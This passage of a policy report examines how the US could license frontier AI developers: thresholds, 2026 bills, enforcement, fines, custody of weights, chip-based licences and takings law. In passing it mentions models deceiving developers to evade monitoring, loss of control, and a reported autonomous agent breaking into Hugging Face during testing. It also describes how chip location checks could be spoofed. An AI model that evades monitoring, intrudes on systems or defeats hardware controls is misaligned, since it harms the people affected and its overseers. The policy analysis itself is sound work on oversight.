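Generating the text takes more compute than training on it. The large model uses about two operations per active parameter for each token it writes, which comes to 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Even if a regulator counted both steps, the total of 9.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> would be below ControlAI's threshold, the lowest discussed here. The smaller model would probably be worse at most things, but it might come close to the large model in one dangerous skill if its training text focused on that skill.

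A regulator could add the original model's compute to that of any model derived from it. The FRONTIER Act does this in part by counting the original training together with any later changes to the same model. The Act would therefore probably still cover a developer that shrank the licensed model by deleting some of its weights, but probably not one that trained a new model from scratch on the old one's answers.

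If the commerce secretary ordered a halt to the original model, the order would also cover later models trained largely on its answers, but it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly worked with them. Someone unconnected to them who had bought the answers from a data broker could carry on. ControlAI would close this gap by banning certain dangerous capabilities in models of any size, but a regulator would first have to find the small models that had them, and there could be thousands.

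The best chance to prevent this may be when the large model is released. Approval for release could come with a limit on how much text any one customer may generate, or a requirement that the developer watch for customers who seem to be collecting training data. Either condition would slow distillation, although a determined customer could open many accounts.

### Conditions for safety and conditions for a public trust

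A safety licence would contain conditions that reduce the chance or scale of harm:

- **Testing.** The developer tests for named dangers before it uses a model in-house as well as before release. ARI lists weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, automated AI research and loss of control.
- **Security.** It protects the weights from thieves, with stronger protection for more capable models.
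- **A safety case.** It explains why the test results show that the planned use is acceptably safe.
- **Incident reports.** Under the House of Representatives bill, a developer would have 72 hours to report events such as a theft of weights, a loss of control, or a model that deceived its developer to get around monitoring.

A public trust would add conditions about who benefits and who has a say:

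- **Access.** The developer reserves some capacity for universities, public services or people who could not otherwise afford it.
- **Benefit-sharing.** It pays part of its revenue to the public or into a fund for the digital commons.
- **Public representation.** Someone who represents the public can inspect the accounts and object to renewal.
- **Handover.** The developer helps another operator take over when the licence ends.

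All the proposals compared below are safety proposals, and none of the published ones requires anything on the second list. This is partly because safety conditions are easier to agree on. Nearly everyone opposes the theft of a dangerous model, but people disagree about whether hospitals, schools or foreign governments should get access to a useful one first.

Some licence conditions could serve both safety and public benefit. If independent researchers get discounted access to a model, they may find flaws that its developer missed, and the public also gets some use out of the model. A safety regulator could justify the discount only as far as it improved testing, so it would have no reason to offer a historian the same discount as a virologist.

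Advocates of safety conditions disagree most sharply about using AI systems to help build other AI systems. ControlAI would forbid the practice, because each improved system could improve the next until people lost control. ARI would require developers to disclose every quarter how much of their research AI does and how closely people review it. A ban would be safer if runaway improvement is likely, but it would disrupt far more work than disclosure would, because developers already use AI in their research. Disclosure would show officials whether the danger was growing, but they would need a separate power to act on it.

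### Which proposals of 2026 are licences?

OpenAI supports a mandatory federal test before release, but not a licence. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would assign the testing to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. CAISI could recommend changes to a model but could not block its release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

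The drug law of 1938 also had a deadline. The FDA had only 60 days to refuse a new drug, and if it did nothing, the company could start selling it. Congress extended the deadline to 180 days in 1962. Even the 1938 law was stronger than OpenAI's plan, because an official who found a problem in time could keep the drug off the market.

In September, Senate negotiators were considering a stronger measure, according to *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). Developers would have a duty to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophes, and the government could block the release of models it judged unsafe. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have.

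| Proposal | Trigger | Main duties | Power to stop a model | Does it license developers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House of Representatives, FRONTIER Act | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with extra duties for larger companies | Public reports, incident reports, audits and outside assessment | Commerce secretary, for imminent catastrophic risk | No, it licenses assessors |
| Senate negotiators' draft | The most advanced capabilities | Design products to prevent catastrophes | Government, subject to challenge in court | Unclear |
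| OpenAI | The most capable models | Federal test before release, audits, security | None | No |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Very large models, plus high AI revenue or research spending | Testing, safety plans, outside evaluators | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | No |
| ARI | 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $100 million a year on training | Meet federal standards, admit examiners, disclose automated research | Government for 72 hours, then longer if it petitions a court | No |
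| ControlAI | 10<sup>25</sup> operations, with separate triggers for data centres and applications | Get a licence and follow an approved safety plan | The regulator can refuse a licence or order a shutdown | Yes |

ControlAI's plan is clearly a licence. The Ban Superintelligence Act, which Sanders backs, would also license advanced AI development. The FRONTIER Act is a registration rule. It resembles a licence in that a large developer could not operate a frontier model without filing a statement each year and paying a fee. But the statement covers matters such as ownership and contact details, and the Act gives officials no power to reject a complete one because the model is dangerous.

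The Senate draft would create a licence if its wording required developers to wait for clearance before releasing a model. If developers could release a model unless the government intervened, officials would instead have a veto, and they would have to find the danger in time to use it.

Anthropic says its bill would give the government "the ability to block or deter dangerous deployments", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*. But Baker Botts explains that a judge would have to agree, and that the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. The government would carry the burden of proof, which a licence would place on the developer.

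None of these proposals had become law by December 2026. One of the FRONTIER Act's lead sponsors was reworking it after the November elections. Anthropic's bill was still an early private draft in November, and the Senate negotiators had published no text by mid-September. Unpassed bills lapse when Congress's term ends in early January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. By then, John Thune and Ted Cruz, the Republican senators who led the Senate talks, will have lost control of the chamber and of the committee that was to consider the bill.

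### Private overseers

Some critics of licensing want private organisations to do most of the checking. They argue that government cannot pay enough to hire AI experts and would update its tests too slowly. Ball's scheme, described earlier, is voluntary, but the FRONTIER Act would make private checks compulsory for the largest developers. Each would have to hire a licensed assessor, which would report to the government at least every six months. An assessor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

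Developers may choose lenient assessors. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage investments, and those agencies gave top ratings to many investments that later failed. To prevent this, the FRONTIER Act requires assessors to be independent of the industry. An assessor could also lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be unsafe, unless it had warned of the problem and the developer had ignored the warning.

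The Act weakens this discipline by protecting assessors from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes. Victims could sue only over death or serious injury, and only if they proved wilful misconduct. ARI thinks assessors should be liable for negligence once the public depends mainly on their work. Without some protection, though, few firms might agree to assess a model that could cause billions of dollars in damage. ARI accepts that limited protection could help the industry get started.

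ARI also doubts that enough competent assessors exist. It would have government examiners carry out all examinations at first. Later, each developer would face one examination by the government and another by a private assessor of its choice. If the private industry matured, the government would assign a second private assessor instead of examining every developer itself, though it would still carry out some examinations. Developers would pay fees into a fund controlled by the regulator. This plan is slower and more expensive than relying on private assessors from the start, but it would let the government notice if private assessors became too lenient.

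Private overseers could also work within a licensing system. A regulator could accept their tests as evidence but make the final decision itself. This would ease the shortage of government experts without letting a company that depends on developers for income decide whether those developers' models are safe.

### Supervising large companies

Another option is entity-based regulation, which applies to companies above a certain size instead of to particular models. A large developer may have dozens of models, some of which it never releases, and the same security team may protect all of them. Officials who supervise the whole company can examine that team once. They can also see when the company uses a model to speed up its own research, which a rule about releases would not cover.

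A company would also find it harder to hide $10 billion in spending than to redesign a training run to stay just below a compute threshold. Because the FRONTIER Act counts affiliates together, a developer could not avoid the Act's spending thresholds by splitting into smaller companies.

The weakness of exempting small developers is that they can also build dangerous models. The company in the example above spent $170 million on a frontier model, and someone who distilled it might spend a few million. The exemption makes little sense if the danger lies mainly in what a model can do, but size is a reasonable guide to who should need a licence if the danger lies mainly in research that only the richest developers can afford.

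The two approaches are fairly compatible. Congress could require approval for any training run above a compute threshold and continuous supervision of the largest developers. The start-up would need approval for its one large run but would not have inspectors permanently in its offices.

### Would licensing protect the companies already in front?

Critics object that a licence helps the companies that already have one. An established developer can spread the cost of lawyers and tests over billions of dollars in revenue, while a newcomer has to pay before it has sold anything. *Certified Safe* accepts that its process could be too burdensome for small or new companies.

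The history of other licensed industries gives this objection some support. Broadcasters' licences came to protect them from rivals, especially after Congress changed the renewal rules in 1996. NuScale, a newcomer to nuclear power, spent about $500 million and more than two million hours of work preparing its application for a small reactor. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission certified the design in 2023, six years after NuScale applied.

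Licensing can also keep useful products from people who need them. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs introduced each year in the United States had fallen by more than half after Congress tightened the rules in 1962. New drugs became rarer in Britain too, so the law was probably only part of the cause. But regulators may worry too little about patients who die waiting for a drug, because they are harder to identify than patients killed by a bad one.

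The same history shows that a careful regulator can prevent great harm, even if it also delays some good medicines. Congress passed the 1962 law after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad. *Certified Safe* counts only 17 abnormal births in the United States, where Frances Kelsey of the FDA had refused to approve the drug.

Supporters of AI licensing usually reply that a high threshold would exempt nearly everyone. Under *Certified Safe*, a start-up that builds a tutoring service on someone else's model would not need a licence, and neither would a university that trains a small model. A company that can spend $170 million on one run can probably afford to test the resulting model. This reply is a weaker defence of ControlAI's plan, which would also license applications and fairly small data centres.

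Fees can also depend on the applicant's size. The FDA charges more than $4 million to review a major new drug application, but it can waive the fee for a small company's first one. The FRONTIER Act would collect registration fees only from large developers. But lower fees would not help much with the cost of preparing an application, which was NuScale's main expense. Free standard tests from the government would help more.

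The leading developers may also no longer want licences. When Altman called for a licensing agency in 2023, critics suspected that he wanted to keep out competitors. By 2026 his company, OpenAI, was arguing that the government should test models without being able to block them. OpenAI may still benefit from rules that smaller rivals find expensive, but it evidently does not think it needs licensing to stay ahead.

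Delay would probably hurt newcomers more than fees would. The FDA usually takes six to ten months to review a drug after trials end. If officials took that long over an AI model, competitors might overtake it before it went on sale. An established developer could keep selling its earlier models while it waited, but a newcomer would have nothing to sell. Congress could set a deadline, as OpenAI suggests, but if models were approved automatically at the deadline, a shortage of staff could let a dangerous one through. It would be safer to let developers sell limited access to vetted customers while they waited, as long as early tests had found nothing alarming.

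## How would a licence be enforced and withdrawn?

A regulator could enforce a licence fairly well against a domestic developer that still controls its model's weights. The regulator would need ways to discover breaches, and penalties large enough to matter to a very rich company. Revoking the licence would be harder, because the weights would still exist and many people might depend on the model. Once someone has published or stolen the weights, revoking the licence would achieve very little.

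### How a regulator would learn of a breach

A developer's own reports are the cheapest source of information. Under the House of Representatives bill, the FRONTIER Act, a large developer would report incidents within 72 hours and would normally send the government a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from its in-house use of models. Outsiders have hardly any other way to learn about that use. But a report contains only what the developer has noticed and is willing to admit.

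Incident reporting also depends on how the law defines an incident. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Two days later, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would make companies report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days and let the department order a shutdown. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only systems offered to outsiders and excludes incidents during structured testing. The Hugging Face breach began during an internal test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have required OpenAI to report it.

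Auditors can check for information that a developer leaves out. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer's annual auditor could see its records and systems and question its staff, although the developer could require the auditor to read documents on its premises and could limit note-taking. The auditor would check whether the developer had followed its own safety framework. The audit could expose a broken commitment, but a developer whose framework committed it to very little would pass easily.

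Resident inspectors, who work at the developer's offices, could notice problems between audits, such as a training run starting early or a team skipping a test. But a few inspectors can't watch thousands of employees. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had inspectors stationed at the Peach Bottom plant, but it learned from a tip that operators there were sleeping on duty.

Whistleblowers are the best source on deliberate concealment, because someone usually has to carry it out. But they may know only part of what happened, and they risk losing their jobs and shares. A bill to protect AI whistleblowers has been waiting for a committee vote since May 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast. Congress could also reward whistleblowers with money. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, gives them 10% to 30% of the money it collects in large cases. Such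 rewards would encourage weak accusations as well as good ones, so the regulator would need staff to check them.

Cloud companies' records can expose a training run that the developer has hidden. Suppose a developer declares the run described earlier, which needed 39,000 chips for three months, but its cloud company billed it for 60,000. The other 21,000 chips could have performed about 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in that time, enough for a second model well above ControlAI's threshold. An inspector would have to examine the computer logs to find out whether the developer used those chips to train a model or to answer customers' questions. A developer that owns its chips has no cloud bill, but the chip maker knows how many it bought.

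Nvidia has a tool that verifies which chips a data centre has and where they are. It covers more than 100,000 chips, and Nvidia will require some specialist cloud companies outside the United States to use it, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for companies that don't comply. Knowing where chips are would help a regulator find an undeclared data centre, but it wouldn't help the regulator work out what the chips there are computing.

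The regulator would need people who can interpret this evidence. Smith wants it to have its own experts in machine learning, cybersecurity and computer engineering, and enough computing power to run experiments. In 2024 most machine-learning experts worked in companies and universities. Hiring 200 of them at $1 million a year each would cost $200 million a year, which a developer with annual revenue of $60 billion takes in about every 29 hours. Developers' fees could easily pay these salaries, but Congress would have to exempt the agency from ordinary federal pay limits.

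Expertise matters even more if the rules are vague. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, recommend starting with broad principles and making them more specific as regulators learn. They argue that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules for a new technology, but accept that principles cost more to enforce. Proving that a developer's testing was inadequate takes an inspector much more skill than proving that the developer skipped a required test.

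### From a correction order to revocation

Most breaches would not justify closing a company, so a licensing law needs milder responses too:

1. **Correction order.** The developer must fix a problem by a deadline, for example by repeating a badly designed test.
2. **Fine.** The developer pays for a breach that it hid or failed to fix.
3. **Suspension of one activity.** The developer must stop letting customers retrain a model, for example, but may keep selling its answers.
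4. **Suspension of the licence.** The developer must stop all licensed work until it meets stated conditions.
5. **Revocation.** The developer loses its permission and can get it back only by making a new application.

The regulator should be able to skip steps in the enforcement process. A correction order is enough for a developer that files a report two days late, but a developer should have to stop at once if someone is using its model to build a weapon.

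The FRONTIER Act has versions of the first four responses, although it doesn't create a developer's licence that could be revoked. The largest developers would have 14 days to say how they would fix problems found by their outside assessors. The commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or in-house use for up to 45 days. After that, he could issue a 90-day order and renew it for as long as the danger remained imminent. An order could apply only to particular users or purposes, so he could cut off anonymous customers but let a hospital keep using the model. Each order would have to state the conditions for ending it.

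Even without a licensing law, the American government forced Anthropic in June 2026 to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

### What a fine means to a very rich company

A developer with $60 billion in annual revenue takes in about $164 million a day, or $114,000 a minute. The table compares these amounts with the maximum fines in the two American bills and in the EU's AI Act, which is already law.

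| Maximum fine | Breach | Equivalent in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 a day | Operating without registration, under the FRONTIER Act | 5 seconds |
| $1 million a day | Breaking reporting or audit rules, under the FRONTIER Act | 9 minutes |
| $2 million a day | Ordinary breaches of the AI Kill Switch Act | 18 minutes |
| $10 million a day | Defying an emergency order, under the FRONTIER Act | An hour and a half |
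| $20 million a day | Defying an emergency order, under the AI Kill Switch Act | 3 hours |
| 3% of worldwide turnover | Breaches by developers of general-purpose models, under the EU's AI Act | 11 days |

At $1 million a day, fines for a breach that lasted a whole year would total $365 million, which is only about two days' revenue for this developer. The government could collect more by proving several breaches at once. The EU's maximum fine for this developer would be $1.8 billion, though the European Commission could impose much less.

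A fine deters a company only if the company expects to lose more from a breach than it gains. Suppose a developer could earn an extra $300 million by skipping a test and releasing a model a month early, with a one in four chance of getting caught. To deter it, the fine would have to exceed $1.2 billion. Thirty daily fines of $1 million would total only $30 million, so the developer would still gain by cheating. If its turnover were $60 billion, a fine of 3% would be $1.8 billion, which would be enough. But if the chance of getting caught fell to one in ten, the expected fine would be only $180 million, less than the gain. Better inspection can therefore deter as much as a larger fine.

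Revenue is only a rough guide to how much a fine hurts a developer. A developer with a 10% profit margin would lose nearly a third of its yearly profit to a $1.8 billion fine. A developer running at a loss would have to pay with investors' money.

A developer fined $10 million a day for ignoring a shutdown order would keep about 94% of its revenue. The FRONTIER Act would therefore also require courts to order compliance once the government had proved a violation, and anyone who wilfully broke an emergency order could go to prison for up to ten years. Executives who may not worry much about a fine that shareholders pay are still unlikely to risk prison for a few weeks' sales.

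Suspension can cost more than any of these fines. If all the developer's revenue came from the suspended models, it would lose about $4.9 billion in 30 days. But its customers would lose their service too, so large fines are a better response to a serious breach that poses no immediate danger.

### What happens to the weights

A developer that loses its licence still has the model's weights, a file that it could run in secret, sell or lose to a thief. This makes revocation harder to enforce than it is for a bar, where people would soon notice if the owner kept serving drinks. The FRONTIER Act would leave this problem largely unsolved. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes the risk from storing a model, but an emergency order could restrict only development, deployment and in-house use. The Act does not specify who should hold the weights after a licence is withdrawn, or whether they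 should be deleted.

The right remedy depends on why the developer lost its licence. If the model is dangerous, giving it to another company would not remove the danger. If the developer lied to inspectors or had poor security, the model might be safe with an honest and secure operator. If a public trustee just preferred another operator, deleting the model would destroy something meant to benefit the public.

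| Option | When it makes sense | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The model is too dangerous for anyone to keep | It is irreversible, and a hidden copy may survive |
| Sealed custody | The model is dangerous, but investigators may need it | Thieves may target the sealed copy |
| Transfer to another licensee | The model is safe, but its developer is not | Few companies could run it, and the one chosen would gain market power |
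| State-appointed manager | Many people depend on a safe model | Officials could influence what the model says |

Ordering a company to delete a model has some precedent. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, accused the photo-app company Everalbum of misleading its users and made it delete facial-recognition models built from their photos. A regulator could watch a developer wipe its known servers, but an employee might have kept a copy. Deletion could also destroy evidence, so investigators should first finish examining the model or seal a copy.

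To seal a model, the regulator would encrypt the weights, store them offline and split the key between, for example, itself, a court and the developer, so that nobody could open the file alone. Sealing fails if there is another copy that someone can use. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that would encrypt weights before they leave the chip, so that only other approved chips could read them. If a developer had used only such chips, a copy on an employee's laptop would be unreadable.

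Bank regulators have much more experience of removing a company's owners while keeping its service going. California closed Silicon Valley Bank on Friday, March 10, 2023, after customers rushed to withdraw their money. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) took over and moved the deposits to a temporary bank, and by Monday customers could use all their money. The FDIC replaced the chief executive and offered staff extra pay to stay for 45 days. By the end of the month, it had sold much of the business to another bank.

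A manager could similarly run a developer's computers and keep its staff while the regulator looked for a buyer, much as nuclear law allows for a power plant. This would probably be harder than running a bank. Any large bank can hold another's deposits, but few companies have enough chips to run a frontier model for millions of people. The best engineers might leave, and the model would still need protection from theft. The law should also forbid the manager from changing the model's answers except for safety, so that a government could not use revocation to take control of a chatbot.

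### Can a developer become too important to lose its licence?

Users could switch to another company's model without anyone transferring the weights. A person who uses a chatbot to write emails could switch in minutes, but a hospital that has tested its software with one model would have to test it again with another, which might take months. Rival developers would also need enough chips to serve the extra users. If three developers each served a third of the market and one closed, the other two would each need 50% more capacity.

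A regulator might tolerate breaches by a large developer that would lead it to revoke a smaller one's licence. Large banks have had similar protection. In 1984 American regulators rescued Continental Illinois, one of the country's largest banks, because they feared its collapse would bring down others. A developer that expected such protection would have less reason to comply with its licence.

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress required the largest banks to write plans for their own closure, often called living wills. A developer's plan could list the customers who most need continuous service, name a model that could replace its own, and set aside money for the transition. If serving customers cost $20 billion a year, 90 days of service would cost about $5 billion. Hospitals and other essential services could also keep a tested alternative ready.

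Such plans can fail in a crisis. Credit Suisse had one, but when the bank neared collapse in 2023, the Swiss authorities instead arranged its sale to its rival UBS. The sale protected customers but left Switzerland dependent on a single, even larger bank. Moving a developer's customers to its biggest rival could create the same problem, so the regulator should plan for several replacements.

### Licences built into chips

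A regulator could enforce a licence through the chips themselves. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, outline a system in which a chip works at full speed only while it has a valid digital licence. It would work roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a permanent identification number and a public key, which lets the chip check the regulator's signature but not forge it.
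2. The regulator issues a small file that names the chip and allows it a fixed amount of computation. It signs the file with a private key that it keeps secret.
3. The chip checks the signature and its own number. It also rejects any licence older than the last one it used, so the operator cannot reuse an old file.
4. A meter on the chip counts its work, for example in clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a processor.
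5. When the allowance runs out, the chip slows down or stops until its operator gets a new licence.

The regulator would enforce a revocation by not issuing the next licence file. A chip that performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second would use up an allowance of 10<sup>21</sup> operations in about a month. The chip doesn't need an internet connection, because the operator could bring the new licence file on a physical drive, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains.

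Smaller allowances would make a revocation take effect sooner, but a fault in the licensing system could then shut down compliant data centres. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or physical delivery as a backup.

Parts of this technology already exist. Many personal computers check a signature on their basic software before they start, and Intel sells digital licences that unlock extra functions on some of its chips. But O'Gara and colleagues call research on hardware licences for AI "nascent". *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests it may be possible to add licences to today's chips by updating their firmware, the built-in software that controls them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) warns that well-funded attackers might tamper with firmware, whereas protections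 built into the hardware would be more robust but take longer to develop.

Petrie and colleagues would seal each chip in a case that erases its secret keys if anyone tries to open it. The case could also destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses. They are confident that some version of their design would work, but expect early versions to be less secure. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that if attackers found a flaw after the chips were in use, fixing it could mean replacing millions of them.

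Chip makers have reportedly given conflicting answers about whether they can do an easier task, tracking where chips are. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association called a proposed tracking law "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, who supports the law, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

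A simple meter would count computing operations without revealing their purpose. The same amount of computation might train a dangerous model or forecast the weather, so the regulator would still need inspectors to decide who should get a licence.

A government could abuse the power to switch off chips by disabling the computers of a newspaper or a political opponent. An official could also pressure a developer by delaying its next licence, without issuing an order that a court could review. Congress could reduce this second danger by requiring licences to renew automatically unless the regulator made a formal, public decision to refuse.

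A thief who stole the regulator's private key could also issue unlimited licences, and a saboteur who destroyed every copy of the key could disable all the chips. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* recommends encrypted backups in several places, separate keys for different batches of chips, and a rule that several independent parties must approve each use of a key. Including a court or a foreign government among those parties would also make it harder for a president to misuse the system, but requiring several approvals could slow an urgent shutdown.

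### Published weights, theft and foreign developers

Since nobody can recall published weights, a regulator could only make them harder to find and run. It could order websites to remove the file and forbid cloud companies to run it. Cloud companies could look for the file's digital fingerprint, but changing a single weight changes the fingerprint. The regulator therefore has to act before publication, perhaps by requiring a period of restricted access and then separate approval to release the weights. The restricted period would give people time to find dangers and prepare defences, but it would not help if a developer in another country published a similar model.

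Theft is also hard to undo. A model with 400 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 400 gigabytes. A thief with a connection of ten gigabits per second could copy it in little more than five minutes, so a report 72 hours later would come too late to stop the copying. It could still help investigators trace the thief and warn cloud companies. Limits on how fast data can leave a developer's servers would slow a thief down, and encrypting the weights for particular chips would make them much less useful to steal. But an insider with permission to decrypt them might get around both protections.

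A developer abroad can ignore an American revocation unless it wants American customers, investors or chips. Congress could forbid companies to sell unlicensed models in the United States, but it could not easily stop people from downloading them. Chips offer more leverage. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an agreement under which the countries that produce the most advanced chips could require security features in all those chips, including location checks.

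A location check measures how quickly a chip answers a signal from a computer at a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away. O'Gara and colleagues warn that an owner who extracted the chip's secret key could put it in another chip and make that chip answer instead.

The United States is moving towards tighter controls on chips. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on Chinese developers that rent restricted chips through data centres in other countries, according to Lau and colleagues. In December congressional leaders agreed to attach the Chip Security Act, the tracking proposal that Foster supports, to the annual defence bill, although Congress had not yet passed it (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*).

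These controls work only if the government is willing to use them. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. If those chips were as fast as the ones in the earlier example, they would be enough for more than twenty such training runs at once. Chinese companies can also avoid the controls by smuggling chips or buying ones made in China.

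An agreement with China could cover those chips as well. Petrie and colleagues suggest chips that would start a large training run only if several governments approved it, so neither country would have to trust the other with sole control. But each country would have to accept the other's veto over its largest projects. Each could also train models on its older chips, which lack the new controls, until it replaced them.

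## Which constitutional and procedural limits would a US licensing law meet?

A federal law that required a licence for dangerous AI models would probably survive in court if Congress set clear standards and allowed quick appeals. A law that made developers surrender ownership of their models would probably require the government to pay for the models. Congress has passed neither kind of law, so both predictions rest on older cases, including ones about pesticides, raisins, films and encryption. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that government approval of models can be constitutional, but that slow procedure could make it useless. The paper does not analyse compensation for property, the issue that matters most for a public trust.

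### Pesticide secrets and the duty to pay

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. The leading case on business secrets is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co* (1984). Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data, which it had to submit to register its pesticides. The law let officials publish much of the data and use them to assess rivals' products. The Court held that trade secrets are property, then divided Monsanto's data by date:

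- Before October 1972, the law made no promise to keep the data secret, so officials could use them without paying.
- From then until September 1978, the law promised to protect data that qualified as trade secrets. Breaking that promise would be a taking unless Monsanto received adequate compensation.
- From October 1978, the law stated what officials could do with the data. Monsanto knew the terms when it applied, so it had no claim.

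An AI licence could therefore require a developer to submit and even publish test results, if the law set out this requirement in advance and it served a legitimate purpose. Congress should be careful about guaranteeing secrecy, though, because developers could claim compensation if a later law made the same files public.

Justice Sandra Day O'Connor disagreed with the majority about the earliest data. The majority thought a company in a heavily regulated industry should have expected disclosure. In an extract from her opinion held by the O'Connor Institute, she pointed out that the industry was no less regulated after 1972. The majority's reasoning is also weaker for AI developers, because they built their first models under very little regulation.

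xAI is testing these rules in California, where a law in force since January 2026 makes developers publish a summary of their training data. xAI says this destroys its trade secrets. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, doubts that a general summary would do so, because a developer can disclose that it filters its data without explaining how. He finds the state's case weaker for models released since 2022 but before the law took effect, because their developers can no longer avoid the condition by staying out of California.

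In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend California's AI disclosure law. The ruling did not necessarily reject xAI's legal theory. *Trade Secrets 2026* (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, 2026) reports that the order accepted that datasets could hypothetically be trade secrets but found xAI's claims too abstract. The appeal judges also seemed sceptical of xAI at a hearing in November, according to *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026).

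 If xAI eventually wins, a licensing law could still collect the same information for the regulator's use and keep it confidential.

### Stopping a model without paying for it

The state can often forbid a harmful use of property without compensating the owner. When Kansas banned beer in the 1880s, Peter Mugler's $10,000 brewery lost about three-quarters of its value. The Supreme Court ruled in *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887) that the state owed him nothing, because nobody has a right to use property in ways the legislature reasonably considers harmful.

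Courts now usually weigh the owner's loss, the expectations behind the owner's investment, and the character of the government's action. The government would have a strong defence for banning a model that helps people make pathogens, even if the ban cost the developer billions. Its defence would be much weaker if a public trustee stopped a harmless model because the trustee preferred another operator.

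A licensing law could probably also require developers to accept resident inspectors. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that California had to pay farmers if it let union organisers onto their land, but said that ordinary health and safety inspections would generally not be takings.

### Could a licence make a developer give up ownership?

A federal programme once required raisin growers to set aside up to 47% of their crop in a year for the government, to keep prices up. Marvin and Laura Horne refused, and the government ordered them to pay nearly $700,000. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the programme took the growers' property, even though they had chosen to sell raisins. The government relied on the Monsanto case, but Chief Justice John Roberts replied, "Raisins are not dangerous pesticides; they are a healthy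 snack." He did not consider permission to sell raisins a special benefit that the government could grant in exchange for part of the crop.

A licence that required a developer to disclose a model's dangers would resemble the pesticide law, while one that required it to transfer the weights to the state would resemble the raisin programme. The model's danger alone would not justify the transfer, since the state could require safeguards instead. A clause waiving the developer's claim to own the model probably wouldn't help, because the developer could argue that it signed only to stay in business. The waiver would be more likely to hold if the developer accepted it in return for a subsidy it could have refused.

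The Supreme Court applies a stricter test to conditions on building permits. California would let the Nollan family replace their beach house only if they let the public walk across their beach. The Court held in 1987 that the condition had too little to do with any harm the new house would cause. The Court has since required such conditions to be roughly proportional to the harm, and since 2024 the test has covered conditions set by legislatures as well as by officials.

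Courts may not extend this test from land to AI licences. If they did, a requirement to keep a sealed copy of the weights for investigators would probably pass. Free access for schools would be harder to defend, because it does not reduce the danger that justified the licence. A capped price would be legally safer than free access, since legislatures have long capped utility prices, provided the companies can still earn a fair return.

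### Would the words "public trust" reduce the compensation?

The government could not avoid the duty to pay by declaring that models belong to the public. In the Monsanto case, the U.S. Supreme Court repeated an earlier ruling that a government "may not transform private property into public property without compensation" just by saying so. The Court also noted that a trade secret can be held in trust. That suggests weights could be trust property, but it does not let the state put someone else's weights in trust without paying.

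Whether the government must compensate owners for taking their property can depend on whether the public owned it first. In 1929 the Supreme Court let Maryland demand a tenth of oyster packers' empty shells. In *Horne*, a case about raisins, the Court explained that Maryland's oysters had belonged to the state, whereas the raisins came from the growers' own labour. This distinction weakens the public-trust argument, because the government did not own most of the text that developers used.

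*United States v. Fuller* (1973) helps supporters a little more. The government took land from Arizona ranchers whose revocable permits to graze cattle on nearby federal land made their property more valuable. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the government need not pay for the value those permits added. If Congress gave developers revocable access to a government dataset, it might similarly leave the value of that access out of any compensation. It would still have to pay for the value added by the developer's chips, engineers and other data.

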